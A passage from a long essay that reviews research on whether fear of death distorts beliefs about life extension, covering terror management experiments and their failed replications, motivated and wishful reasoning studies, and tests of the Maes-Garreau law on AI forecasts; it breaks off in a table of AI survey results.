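4. The researchers measure the outcome.

Dental pain is the stricter control topic because, like death, it is unpleasant to think about. If the groups differ, bad mood alone is less likely to explain the difference.

The unrelated task in the third step gives the thought of death time to fade from attention. This delay is needed because the theory distinguishes two kinds of defence. According to *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19*, people deal with a conscious thought of death directly, by suppressing it or telling themselves they are not at risk. Once the thought has left their attention but is still active in the background, they are supposed to fall back on their worldview and self-esteem instead.

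The usual outcome in these experiments is worldview defence, a tendency to favour people who share one's values over people who criticise those values. In a 1994 experiment that later became a test case for the theory, Americans judged the writers of two essays, one for the United States and one against it. Those who had written about death preferred the pro-American writer more strongly than the control group did.

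The other common outcome is death-thought accessibility, or how readily death-related words come to mind. Participants complete word fragments such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffee" or "coffin", and SK_ _L, which can become "skill" or "skull". Usually six of the 20 or 25 fragments have a death-related solution, so scores run from zero to six. The score does not measure distress, since a medical student who had just come from a dissection might write "skull" and "coffin" calmly.

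Researchers can use these tools to test whether a belief protects people from the fear of death. If it does, a death reminder should make people hold the belief more firmly. Evidence for the belief should also make other defences unnecessary and lead people to produce fewer death-related words. Researchers have tested all these predictions on life extension.

### Life extension in the laboratory

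In *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension* (2018), Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues gave some participants a death reminder and some an essay that presented life extension as plausible. Among the less religious participants, either the reminder or the essay lowered belief in an afterlife and raised support for life extension.

The essay's effect is unsurprising, since people generally support a technology more after reading that it is feasible. The death reminder's effect is closer to what critics of transhumanism have in mind, because the reminder contained no information about medicine. It also lowered belief in an afterlife, which is odd if frightened people simply seek any available comfort. Terror management theory can explain this. It predicts that people will cling to the worldview they already have, and a secular person is more likely to trust science than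 to believe in heaven. On that reading, fear strengthens an existing leaning towards technology but does not produce it.

In a statistical analysis, the fall in afterlife belief accounted for the rise in support for life extension, as if participants were exchanging one kind of immortality for the other. But this kind of analysis cannot show which change came first. Growing support for life extension might have weakened participants' belief in an afterlife.

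Vail, Soenke and colleagues (2020) tested the second prediction on atheists in *Natural, But Not Supernatural, Literal Immortality Affirmation Attenuates Mortality Salience Effects*. In their first experiment, 382 atheists read a text that either supported or denied an afterlife, wrote about death or a control topic, and then could defend secular views. The death reminder still made those who read the text supporting an afterlife more defensive. In the second experiment, 360 atheists read about either an afterlife or medical life extension. The death reminder again made the afterlife readers more defensive, but it had no such effect on those who read about life extension.

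The researchers conclude that the prospect of medical immortality can protect atheists from the fear of death. However, atheists who read about medical progress also learn that science, which many of them value highly, is succeeding. Reading something that supported their secular views might have been enough to make them feel less need to defend those views, even without the promise of a longer life. Using a text about an impressive technology unrelated to survival would help separate the two explanations.

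Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Afterlife Beliefs, Life Extension and Gender*, used such a text, about teleportation, in an experiment they had run in 2013. The 110 participants, all American undergraduates (76 women and 34 men), wrote about their own deaths. They then completed two questionnaires, which provided the delay, and read one of three articles, on life extension, consciousness after death or teleportation. The life extension article looked like a page from MIT Technology Review. It described de Grey's research programme as established science and stated that people under 30 would be able to live for up to 1,000 years, which included the students, whose average age was under 19. The students then completed 20 word fragments, and the average numbers of death-related words were as follows.

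| Article | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Life extension | 1.58 | 2.36 |
| Consciousness after death | 2.65 | 1.97 |
| Teleportation | 2.13 | 2.13 |

In the abstract, the researchers write that reading about life extension significantly reduced death-related thoughts among men compared with the control condition. This is true only if the control is the article about consciousness after death (p = .006). Men who read about life extension and men who read about teleportation differed by about half a death-related word, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five (p = .206). The article about consciousness after death may have caused part of the larger difference, since men who read it produced more death-related words than men who read about teleportation. None of the differences among women was significant.

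About eleven men read each article, which is too few to support a conclusion about men in general. The students' religiosity did not change the articles' effects, although it had been central to the 2018 results. The researchers note that the sample was small and that they had not registered their plans in advance, and they recommend repeating the experiment.

*Will Life Extension Affect Our Social Judgments?* (Helm, Lifshin and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies in which people who liked the idea of life extension judged wrongdoers more harshly, and making life extension seem plausible led participants to endorse harsher punishments. Death reminders flashed too briefly for participants to notice also increased harshness, but did not add to the effect of life extension. The researchers had predicted that life extension would increase harshness, though it should have made people more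 lenient if it calmed their fear and fear was what made them harsh. An ordinary explanation for the increase is that someone who expects to live for centuries has more to lose to a violent criminal.

### Gender, religion and science fiction

In Schloendorn's experiment, men were slightly more favourable than women to defeating ageing. *Women Want the Heavens, Men Want the Earth* (Lifshin, Helm and colleagues, 2019), which reported four surveys of 5,000 students in total, also found that men supported life extension more than women did in every survey. Women believed more strongly in an afterlife. Religiosity partly explained the difference in support, as did attitudes to science in the one survey that measured them.

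These results are compatible with men and women managing the same fear in different ways. One would also expect them if fear had little to do with it, since believers in heaven have less to gain from a longer life, and people who follow science news are more likely to have read something encouraging about ageing research.

The Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues measured anxiety about death in surveys on mind uploading published in 2018. They asked people for their moral judgement of a story about a scientist who transfers his mind into a computer. People with more anxiety about death approved of it more, as critics of transhumanism would expect. But familiarity with science fiction also strongly predicted approval, which fits Hofstadter's other suggestion, that many enthusiasts for uploading never outgrew the genre. The surveys also measured moral approval rather than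 belief, and a person can think it would be fine to upload a mind while being certain that nobody ever will.

### Attempts to repeat the basic finding

The experiments on life extension use a method that has done badly in large replications. In the best-known attempt, 21 American laboratories repeated the 1994 two-essay experiment and recruited more than 2,200 participants. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff explain in *Many Labs 4*, an early account of the project, that they also wanted to know whether expert advice matters. About half the laboratories followed a procedure the team had developed with several of the original researchers, and the others designed their own from the published article.

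In the final paper, also called *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) analysed 1,550 participants from 17 laboratories and could not reproduce the finding under any conditions. The death group and the control group differed by 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. The data are therefore compatible with no effect or a very small one, but not a large one.

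Defenders of the theory have raised two objections, one of which concerns the study's timing. Before the results were in, one of the original researchers said they would not run the study between September 2016 and May 2017 because of Donald Trump's election. This concern is reasonable for the essays, since an election can change how students feel about praise of America. But critics of transhumanism rely on a fear that is supposed to shape beliefs in every period, so an effect that an election can cancel gives them little support.

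The other objection concerns the laboratories' sample sizes. In 2020 Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski, one of the theory's founders, argued that the team had departed from its registered plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 people in each group. When they analysed only the laboratories that met this requirement, they found a significant effect.

Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, checked how much the result depends on which participants and laboratories are included. They identified 45 defensible selections, and in 43 of them the data fitted the hypothesis of no effect better than the hypothesis of an effect. The other two favoured an effect only weakly, by factors of 1.5 and 1.7, and each used less than half of the participants. With nearly everyone included, the data were about ten times as probable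 if death reminders had no effect as if they had the same positive effect in every laboratory.

They also reanalysed the selections that Chatard and his colleagues preferred, which contained between 225 and 699 people. The estimated effect grew from 0.08 to 0.18 standard deviations as the selection became stricter, but every estimate was too uncertain to exclude zero. The defenders can therefore fairly argue that Many Labs 4 did not refute their theory, but these results give them no positive evidence for it.

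Smaller replications have mostly failed as well. In *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, Sætrevik and Sjåstad found no increase in patriotism after reminders of death among 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans. In *Are we truly special and unique?*, Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019) tested whether reminding people that they will die like animals makes them like an essay about how humans differ from animals more. They found no evidence of this among 128 volunteers. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, report a set of failures with the standard procedure.

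### Death comes to mind, but not for long

The word-fragment measure has done better. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, collected data from about 3,400 students in 22 laboratories in 11 countries. Some students wrote about death and others about dental pain. Half of all the students then completed word fragments immediately, while the rest first read an article about a renovated hotel. Those who had written about death produced 0.17 more death-related words on average, out of a possible six. The effect is small, but its confidence interval (0.06 to 0.29) excludes zero. Data collection ran for about a year from spring 2020, when pandemic news reminded the control group of death daily too, so the effect might be larger outside a pandemic.

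Students who first read about the hotel produced 0.20 fewer death-related words than those who did the task immediately. Many terror management researchers expect the opposite, because they think people suppress thoughts of death at first and that these thoughts return once attention has moved elsewhere. People here seem to have treated death like any other topic, thinking about it after writing about it and then gradually stopping.

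Rife and colleagues suggest that their result can be reconciled with Many Labs 4 if writing about death brings death to mind without making anyone more patriotic. Alternatively, worldview defence might require a stronger reminder of death than a short writing task can provide. That would preserve the theory, but many of the experiments that seemed to support it used the same task, so their results would need another explanation.

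### What hundreds of studies add up to

Part of the explanation is probably that researchers and journals published the successes and left out many of the failures. In *Managing the terror of publication bias*, Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) applied several statistical methods to between 643 and 825 studies of death reminders and got conflicting answers. They concluded that some of the studies detected real effects, but most had too few participants and many individual findings may be spurious. They advise replicators to follow expert guidance strictly and to expect a correlation of about 0.18 between receiving a death reminder and the outcome.

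A correlation of 0.18 corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.37 standard deviations between two equal groups. Past studies had about 28 people in each group on average, and would detect a difference of that size only about one time in four. An experiment with the 200 people per group that Chen and colleagues recommend would detect it about 19 times in 20. But 0.37 is more than twice the upper end of the range compatible with the Many Labs 4 data, so even this reduced estimate may be too high for the standard experiment.

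*R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a post on the blog Replication Index, draws a harsher conclusion from the same collection of studies. It estimates that only about 11% of all the studies researchers ran, including unpublished ones, would have produced a significant result. The margin of error extends down to 5%, the rate expected by chance if death reminders had no effect. The post treats 15 results as too strong to be luck, but notes that calculation errors or fraud can also produce such results.

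The two sides disagree about how much the studies differ from one another. Chen and colleagues think that good and bad experiments are mixed together, so an average over all of them is uninformative. Replication Index finds no evidence of such variation apart from the 15 exceptions. Its later article, *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025), attributes the conflict between the statistical methods to their use on different sets of studies. Even if Chen and colleagues are right, nobody can yet say which published effects are real, so anyone who wants to rely on a particular experiment needs to see it repeated.

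Another defence of the theory is that a death reminder makes people follow whichever social norm they have in mind, so studies that ignore norms will get inconsistent results. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, combined 64 estimates of this joint effect and obtained an average of 0.34 standard deviations. Correcting for selective publication and flexible analysis gave estimates from −0.36 to 0.15, depending on the method. The corrections are imperfect, but they leave this defence without firm support.

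The experiments on life extension share these weaknesses. Vail and colleagues' second experiment had about 90 people in each of its four groups, far more than usual. But their conclusion depends on a difference between two differences, which is harder to detect than a single difference. If a death reminder shifted the afterlife readers by 0.37 standard deviations and the life extension readers not at all, an experiment of that size would detect the contrast about four times in ten. Their result may be correct, but it needs a replication with several times as many atheists.

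The 2018 finding that death reminders raise support for life extension could be true even if terror management theory is false. Opinions about America have no obvious connection with dying, so it takes a special theory to explain why a death reminder would change them. By contrast, wanting medicine to prevent death after writing about one's own is no stranger than wanting safer roads after seeing a car crash. Many Labs 4 tested opinions about America, so it is weak evidence against the 2018 finding. But Schloendorn's experiment found no effect of questions about death on support for life extension, though it could have missed one.

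### Support is not a forecast

If large replications confirmed that death reminders make people more favourable to life extension, critics would have good evidence that fear of death motivates support for it. They would still have no evidence that this fear distorts people's judgment, because the experiments mostly measure whether participants support the technology or whether reading about it calms them, and seldom measure how likely participants think it is to succeed.

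The participants are a problem too. Most are students who may never have thought about the subject before the experiment, and an article that describes rejuvenation as established science could easily sway them. Kurzweil has defended his forecasts for decades and knows the standard objections. If fear has influenced his estimates, it has presumably done so over years, through what he chose to read and which objections he took seriously, and an hour-long experiment cannot reproduce that process.

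Researchers could test whether reminders of death change people's forecasts about cryonics. In a 2010 study, *Mortality Salience Effects on the Life Expectancy Estimates of Older Adults*, participants estimated how long they would live. A similar experiment could recruit 400 cryonics customers and have half of them write about death and half about dental pain. Both groups would estimate the probability that revival will ever work, read the same mixed report on how well freezing preserves brain tissue, and then estimate the probability again. If the death group gave higher estimates, or gave more weight to the encouraging parts of the report, the reminder would have affected their judgement, since it contained no information about brain tissue.

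A finding of no difference would be harder to interpret, because people who have signed cryonics contracts have already thought about dying in some detail. A brief reminder of death might not frighten them further.

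## How fear can bend a belief about evidence

Years of fear could shape a forecast in ways that a few minutes of writing about death cannot, but psychologists can still study the reasoning through which the fear would have to work. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Kunda (1990) reviewed experiments on people who preferred one conclusion to another and found that they could not simply believe whatever they liked. They searched for a justification that would persuade an impartial observer, and their preference affected how they searched.

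Suppose Maria is 62 and dreads dying. She wants to know how likely it is that a treatment to reverse ageing will reach her in time. A fair reading of the evidence supports a chance of 10%.

### From a wish to a conclusion

Maria starts with what she already knows, and she readily recalls the mice that regained their sight but not the many drugs that worked in mice and then failed in people. Kunda describes experiments in which researchers led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. In one experiment, those who wanted to be introverts recalled more introverted moments from their own lives, and in another they recalled such moments faster.

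People also combine facts into convenient theories. Kunda found that they tend to think their own traits lead to a happy marriage. Maria may reason that she will still be healthy when the treatment arrives because she has never smoked and her grandmother lived to 96. Kunda's review leaves out studies of which information people choose to look at, but the same wish could easily lead Maria to subscribe to a newsletter about longevity research and not to one about failed drug trials.

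She then tests unwelcome evidence more strictly. When she reads that reprogramming might make cells cancerous, she asks how many animals the researchers used and whether they switched on the same genes. She doesn't ask such questions about the reports of better vision, which concern two patients. In one of Kunda's studies, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the risk as serious. Men presumably held similar opinions about caffeine beforehand, so the women's personal stake is a likelier explanation than their prior opinions.

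Maria's wish can also affect when she stops reading, which the psychologist Arie Kruglanski called "freezing". If the first report she finds is encouraging, she stops, and if it is discouraging, she looks for another. If half of all reports are encouraging and she is willing to read up to four, she will finish on an encouraging one 15 times out of 16. She will be badly misled if she treats that last report as settling the matter, but not if she gives every report its proper weight.

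People can also favor experts who tell them what they want to hear. In another caffeine experiment, people with a reason to dislike a study's conclusion thought less of its methods and also doubted the prestige of research institutions. Maria may decide that a gerontologist who expects little progress is defending an old theory, while a company founder who expects a great deal has inside knowledge of the field, even though the founder has a reason to sound optimistic to investors.

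Kunda thought that motives change which rules people apply, as well as how long they search. In one experiment, people estimated how likely it was that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green, given a witness's report and the probability before that report that the car was green. People usually ignore the earlier probability, but those who answered as if they were the green car company's lawyer took it into account, and gave much lower estimates when it was low. Maria has a similar motive to ignore the long record of failed predictions that death was about to end, which is the equivalent of the earlier probability in her case. A critic who wants her to be wrong has a motive to consider only that record.

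However, Kunda writes that people reach the conclusion they want "only to the extent that reason permits". In the caffeine experiment, even people who disliked the conclusion rated the strong parts of the study above the weak ones. Maria might therefore move from 10% to 30%, but she is unlikely to become certain if she knows the evidence well. She is also unlikely to notice the change, because she has read the reports and can give reasons for her opinion of each.

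Careful thought may not protect against motivated reasoning. Kunda suspected that people who expect a mistake to have serious consequences might work harder to justify the belief they want, though no one had properly tested this by 1990. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, who studies how people reason about politics and risk, says that expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they want its conclusion to be true. He adds that seeing this only in people who disagree with us would itself be motivated reasoning.

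However, it can be reasonable to be stricter with unwelcome evidence. A physicist should check a claim of perpetual motion harder than an ordinary result, because she already has good grounds for doubting it. Kunda concedes that prior beliefs could explain the results of many of the studies she reviews. For example, supporters and opponents of capital punishment each criticised the methods of whichever study contradicted them, but they may have found its conclusion implausible as well as unpleasant. Someone who accepts Kurzweil's exponential curves will likewise find a pessimistic forecast about ageing implausible, whether or not he is afraid to die. To show that fear is responsible, a critic needs a comparison like Kunda's with men, between people who hold the same prior beliefs but differ in what they stand to lose.

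### Hope now, error later

In *Optimal Expectations*, the economists Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) propose a reason why people would deceive themselves. People enjoy looking forward to good things, so a hopeful belief makes them happier today, but it also leads to worse decisions, which hurt them later. In their model, people hold whatever beliefs give them the most happiness over their whole lives, counting both effects. Brunnermeier and Parker describe this process as subconscious and assume that people are unaware of their own bias.

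A formula much simpler than theirs illustrates the idea. Let *p* be the probability that the evidence supports, and *b* the probability that Maria comes to believe. Let *a* measure how much comfort she gets from hope, and *c* how much she suffers from being wrong. Her belief settles at the value of *b* that makes the following as large as possible:

*a·b − c(b − p)²*

The first term is the comfort and the second is the penalty for error. The total is greatest where a slight increase in *b* adds as much penalty as comfort. There, *a* = 2*c*(*b* − *p*), so *b* = *p* + *a*/(2*c*). With *p* = 0.10, the results are as follows.

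| Comfort from hope (*a*) | Cost of error (*c*) | Maria's belief (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.20 |

The loss depends on the square of the error, so small errors cause very little loss. In the first row, moving from 0.10 to 0.11 adds 0.004 of comfort and 0.0001 of loss. Brunnermeier and Parker get the same result in their model, where a little optimism usually brings a noticeable gain and a negligible loss. On this view, almost everyone should be slightly too hopeful about things that matter to them.

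The bias should be largest when the emotional stakes are high and mistakes carry no penalty. Long-range forecasts about death meet both conditions. Fear of dying raises *a*, and someone who predicts in 2026 that medicine will defeat ageing by 2045 can't be proved wrong for 19 years, while a weather forecaster can be proved wrong the next day. Brunnermeier and Parker note that weather forecasters and the people who set published betting odds make very accurate predictions, apparently not just because they get more practice.

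Being wrong does Maria little harm if she only enjoys thinking about her belief. But if she is about to spend her savings at an unproven clinic, the error could ruin her, and the model predicts that she will judge the evidence more soberly.

The simplified formula is unrealistic because it adds the same amount to any starting probability. In the first row, it would raise a 1% chance to 21%. Kunda's work suggests that Maria could not move so far without finding arguments to support the change.

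### Threatened shocks

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) tested whether fear has this effect in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*. In their first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory wore a wrist device that could give a painful but harmless electric shock. A striped patch appeared on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and each person said whether the stripes tilted left or right. Before each trial they learned which direction was dangerous. If the patch tilted that way, they had a one in three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds.

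Participants' answers had no effect on the shocks, and correct answers could earn them money, so their best strategy was to report what they saw. They were right 72.3% of the time when the patch was safe and 68.6% of the time when it was dangerous. Some had apparently persuaded themselves that they had seen the safe pattern.

Three further experiments, with 1,054 people online, replaced the shock with a loss of money. Across all four experiments, average accuracy was 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for dangerous ones. Two of the experiments also included trials without a threat, where accuracy fell between that for safe and dangerous patterns, so fear did not simply make people worse at the task. The effect was about as large among people who correctly answered a question on whether their responses could cause a loss, so a mistaken belief that they controlled the outcome does not explain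 it.

Ambiguity made the bias worse in every experiment. With the shocks, the gap between safe and dangerous patterns was about 2.4 percentage points when the tilt was easy to see and about 8 points when it was hardest to see. This is a problem for Maria, because the evidence on whether medicine will reverse ageing in her lifetime is far more ambiguous than the tilt of the stripes.

Paying people for accuracy reduced their wishful thinking much less than the economists' model predicts. In the second experiment, the gap was 16.6 points when a correct answer could earn £0.10 and 17.0 points when it could earn £8. People reported concentrating harder and took longer to answer for the larger prize, but were no more accurate. The bias cost them about £0.87 each in expected winnings, roughly what they could have earned in ten minutes of other work on the same website. Increasing the possible loss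 from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious, but did not significantly increase their wishful thinking.

In the fourth experiment, participants saw 100 red and blue dots and had up to 40 seconds to say which colour was in the majority. They could count the dots if they wished. A larger prize did reduce the bias among the 38% who sometimes counted. The few who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that incentives work when they lead people to collect clearer evidence, which leaves less room for self-deception. They reject Brunnermeier and Parker's view that people weigh the comfort of a belief against the losses it may cause.

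A bet on the date of longevity escape velocity might therefore do little to improve Maria's judgement unless it made her read the trial results. Even then, she could not work out an answer about 2045 by counting.

The fifth experiment, with 600 people, compared losses with gains. Half started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever a certain pattern appeared, while the others started with nothing and gained £0.50 each time. Expected earnings were the same for both groups. Those facing losses showed wishful thinking of about 14 points. Those hoping for gains were pessimistic by about 5 points, perhaps because they were hedging. If they correctly said they had not seen the winning pattern, the prize for accuracy would make up for the missing gain.

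If this difference extends to beliefs about ageing, a person who dreads death would be prone to wishful thinking, because they see death as a loss. A person who is content with 85 years but would enjoy another hundred might not be, because they see life extension as a gain. This gives some support to the critics' suspicion of fear in particular. But the participants were judging stripes, and they faced a shock within seconds rather than death at some unknown date.

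### People at risk of Huntington's disease

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied people facing a much more serious threat, Huntington's disease. Symptoms of this inherited brain disorder usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. The disease had no cure. Someone with one affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the gene that causes it, and everyone who carries that gene eventually develops the disease. A blood test with a laboratory cost of $200 to $300 shows for certain whether a person carries the gene.

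The study followed 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk and untested when they joined. Over about ten years, only about 7% took the test. At each visit, an examiner looked for early signs of the disease, and participants estimated their chance of carrying the gene. Those with few signs put it at about 40% on average, when the true figure was about 50%. Untested people whose signs the examiner considered unmistakable gave an average estimate of only 52%, and 11% of them said there was no chance they carried the gene.

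Many of them also planned their lives as if they were healthy. People who were sure that they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who were sure that they did not. Those who were uncertain retired at the same rate as those who were sure they did not carry it, rather than at a rate in between, as might be expected. Only the group with the strongest signs showed some tendency to retire sooner. Pregnancy, divorce and major financial changes followed a similar pattern.

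Oster and colleagues explain this with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model. A person who has not taken the test can still hope, and a bad result would end that hope. If hoping brings enough comfort, refusing even a free test can be the better choice. The model also explains why people with more symptoms were more likely to take the test, since living as if healthy becomes a worse mistake as the risk rises.

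People with the most visible symptoms were the most likely to report no risk at all. This is the most striking result but also the least secure evidence that fear distorts belief, because the disease itself could explain it. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that the disease damages parts of the brain that people need to recognise their own disabilities. Patients overrate their own abilities but judge other people's accurately, and there are signs of this years before diagnosis. The economic model predicts the opposite result, because acting on a false belief should do more harm as the disease becomes more certain. Some participants may also have missed the early signs, since the examiners did not share their ratings with them.

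Damage from the disease can't explain optimism among people who didn't carry the gene. But the bias was modest among people with few symptoms, who put their risk at about 40% when it was about 50%. They are the better guide to how a healthy person might think about ageing.

The participants also played down a threat to their lives, whereas critics accuse Kurzweil of overestimating the chance of a rescue. In the model, the two errors are equivalent because both make a good outcome seem more likely, but people may find one much easier to make than the other. Someone frightened of old age can ignore it without taking any interest in rejuvenation research.

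### Failures to find wishful thinking

Other researchers have looked for wishful thinking and failed to find it. In Bar-Hillel and Budescu's *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1995), participants looked at a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and estimated the chance of drawing one of the colours at random. Their estimates were no higher when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money.

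Earlier experiments had seemed to show the opposite. In one from 1951, which Kunda describes, children guessed whether the next card from a pack would have a picture on it. More of them guessed that it would when pictures earned them a point than when pictures lost them one. But a child can guess "picture" hopefully and still know that the chances are poor. A 2007 review by Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl, which Engelmann and colleagues summarise, found that wishes affected what people predicted, but found no such effect on the probabilities they stated or on their confidence.

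If the same is true of forecasts about ageing, "I'm going to make it to 2045" may be a hopeful guess from someone who would put the chance at 15% if asked. A critic should therefore ask for a probability before calling the speaker deluded.

In *Predicting World Cup results*, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar looked again for wishful thinking, this time in football, where it is notorious. People promised money if a randomly chosen team won its next match rated that team's chances higher than did people promised money if its opponent won. But labelling a team the "target", without promising money, had a similar effect. Attention to an outcome may be enough to make it seem more likely. That could affect Maria, who thinks about rejuvenation every day, but also a researcher who works on rejuvenation full time and is calm about death.

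Engelmann and colleagues argue that these studies found little wishful thinking because most of them offered gains, which produce less anxiety than losses. Their fifth experiment supports this, although Bar-Hillel and Budescu's draws also included losses. On the present evidence, fear can produce wishful thinking in some conditions, but that is not enough to assume it has done so in a particular person.

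### When fear makes people expect the worst

Fear can also have the opposite effect. Some people expect the worst so that they will be less disappointed, a habit psychologists call defensive pessimism. Engelmann and colleagues found that most participants leaned towards the safe pattern, but some leaned towards the dangerous one. Scores on a defensive pessimism questionnaire weakly predicted who would do so, and the relationship was significant only after the researchers excluded people who had found the instructions hard to follow.

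The simplified formula can represent this with a negative value of *a*, which means that hope distresses the person more than it calms them. If *a* is −0.4 and *c* is 4, Maria's belief falls from 0.10 to 0.05. De Grey describes a bias of this kind in people who dismiss rejuvenation research to avoid raising their hopes.

Anxiety can also make dangers seem more likely. In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a newspaper-style account of a death and then estimate how many people die from various causes. The account raised their estimates for many causes, including ones unrelated to the story. After the attacks of September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and her colleagues asked one group in a national sample of Americans to write about what frightened them in the attacks and another to write about what angered them. In *Effects of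 Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003), they reported that the fear group gave higher estimates of future risks than the anger group.

Fear of death could therefore inflate estimates of catastrophe, including catastrophe from AI. The investor Marc Andreessen made a related argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he calls the fear that AI will kill everyone a moral panic. He says earlier technologies, such as electric lighting, cars and radio, set off similar panics. Past false alarms are a fair reason to start with a low estimate of the danger, just as past failed prophecies are a fair reason to start with a low estimate of the chance of defeating death. But he doesn't measure anyone's anxiety or show that more anxious people give higher estimates after seeing the same evidence. He also invests in AI companies, which gives him a motive to find the danger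 small.

Fear of death alone does little to predict what someone will believe about AI. Yudkowsky was already very conscious of his own mortality when he was optimistic about AI, before he came to expect catastrophe. A critic who attributes his early view to hope and his later one to dread would need to explain why the same fear led to opposite beliefs.

Fear may lead to comforting beliefs when people can do nothing about a threat, and to alarm when they can still act. Participants in the shock experiments could not avoid the shocks. Engelmann and colleagues suggest testing whether wishful thinking would decrease if people could pay to prevent the bad outcome. If it did, frightened people might be too hopeful about ageing while they can only wait for a treatment, and too gloomy about AI if they think protest or regulation could stop it.

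## Whether predicted dates fall within the predictor's lifetime

Someone who dreads dying has a motive to expect rescue in time to benefit from it, and this might show in the dates they predict. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, proposed a law to this effect in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog, The Technium.

Kevin Kelly named the Maes-Garreau Law after two people who had noticed before him that predicted dates tend to fall within the predictor's lifetime. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had colleagues who hoped to escape death by uploading their minds. For a talk in 1993, she collected everyone she could find who had publicly predicted uploading and compared each predicted date with the year the predictor would turn 70. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose account Kelly quotes, the years matched in every case. The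 journalist Joel Garreau had seen a similar hope in people's expectations of other technologies.

Maes did not write up her talk or keep the data, so nobody can check her results. Kelly therefore gathered all the predictions of the Singularity he could find, along with the predictors' birthdates. Half of the predicted dates fell within the predictor's lifetime, on the generous assumption that everyone would live to 100.

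Maes reported dates near the end of the predictor's life, as one would expect from people who hope to be saved just in time. Kelly's law is much weaker, requiring only that most favourable predictions fall somewhere within the predictor's lifetime. As an explanation that doesn't involve fear, he suggests that people struggle to imagine the world after their own deaths and so set their predictions in a future they can picture.

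The Scientific American column *In the Year 9595* expresses suspicion of any prophet who expects the biggest event in history within his own lifetime, and a wish to hear, for once, a date such as 2525 or 7510. The suspicion is reasonable, since any particular generation is unlikely to be the one that sees the event. But someone who expected uploading in 7510 would have little reason to write a book about it, so readers would mostly hear from people who expect it soon even if nobody's forecast were distorted.

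### Why a simple count misleads

Suppose a hypothetical group of forecasters has equal numbers at every age from 30 to 70. All of them will live to 80, and all expect human-level AI in 20 years, without considering their own deaths. Three quarters of the group, everyone under 60, have then predicted it within their own lifetimes. The quarter who are between 55 and 65 have predicted it within five years of their own deaths. A simple count would seem to support both Kelly and Maes.

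To avoid this mistake, a researcher has to compare forecasts made at about the same time by people of different ages. If people choose dates close to when they expect to die, 30-year-olds should predict a wait of about 50 years and 70-year-olds a wait of about ten, so the wait should shorten by one year for each extra year of age. If their own deaths don't influence their forecasts, the wait should be about the same at every age.

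Asking the same people again some years later also helps show whether they base their predictions on when they expect to die. Those who do should give roughly the same date as they grow older, while those who always say "in 20 years" will push the date a year later every year.

### Tests on forecasts of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. For 55 of them, they could estimate when the predictor would die. Only 12 of these predictions (22%) fell within five years of that date, and they concluded that the evidence did not support the Maes-Garreau law. An earlier post by Armstrong, *AI timeline predictions*, had put the figure at 6 out of 37 (16%).

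These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what would happen by chance. The 22% is close to the 25% in the imaginary group, whose members never thought about death. The assumption of a shared waiting time is also plausible, since over a third of the 95 predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala mention a possible motive for choosing that range that is unrelated to death. Such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant, but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their current career.

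Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also reported that experts' predictions look just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The count of predictions near the predictor's death doesn't depend on that comparison.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a better test on a later version of the same database. The correlation between a predictor's age and the number of years they expected to wait was −0.017, almost exactly zero. A strong tendency to predict dates near one's own death would produce a clearly negative correlation.

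Even so, the database mixes forecasts from several decades, made by people who chose to publish them. Large surveys of AI researchers avoid both problems because they ask everyone at the same time and include people who would never have announced a date. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from 2016, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports one from 2019, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest, from 2023. None of these papers includes an analysis by age, but each has a rough substitute for age.

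| Survey | Researchers | Substitute for age | Effect on the expected wait for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352, of whom 259 answered this question | Years since starting a PhD | Slightly longer for senior researchers, not significant (p = 0.47) |
| 2019 | 289 | Years since first degree | Slightly shorter for older researchers, not significant |
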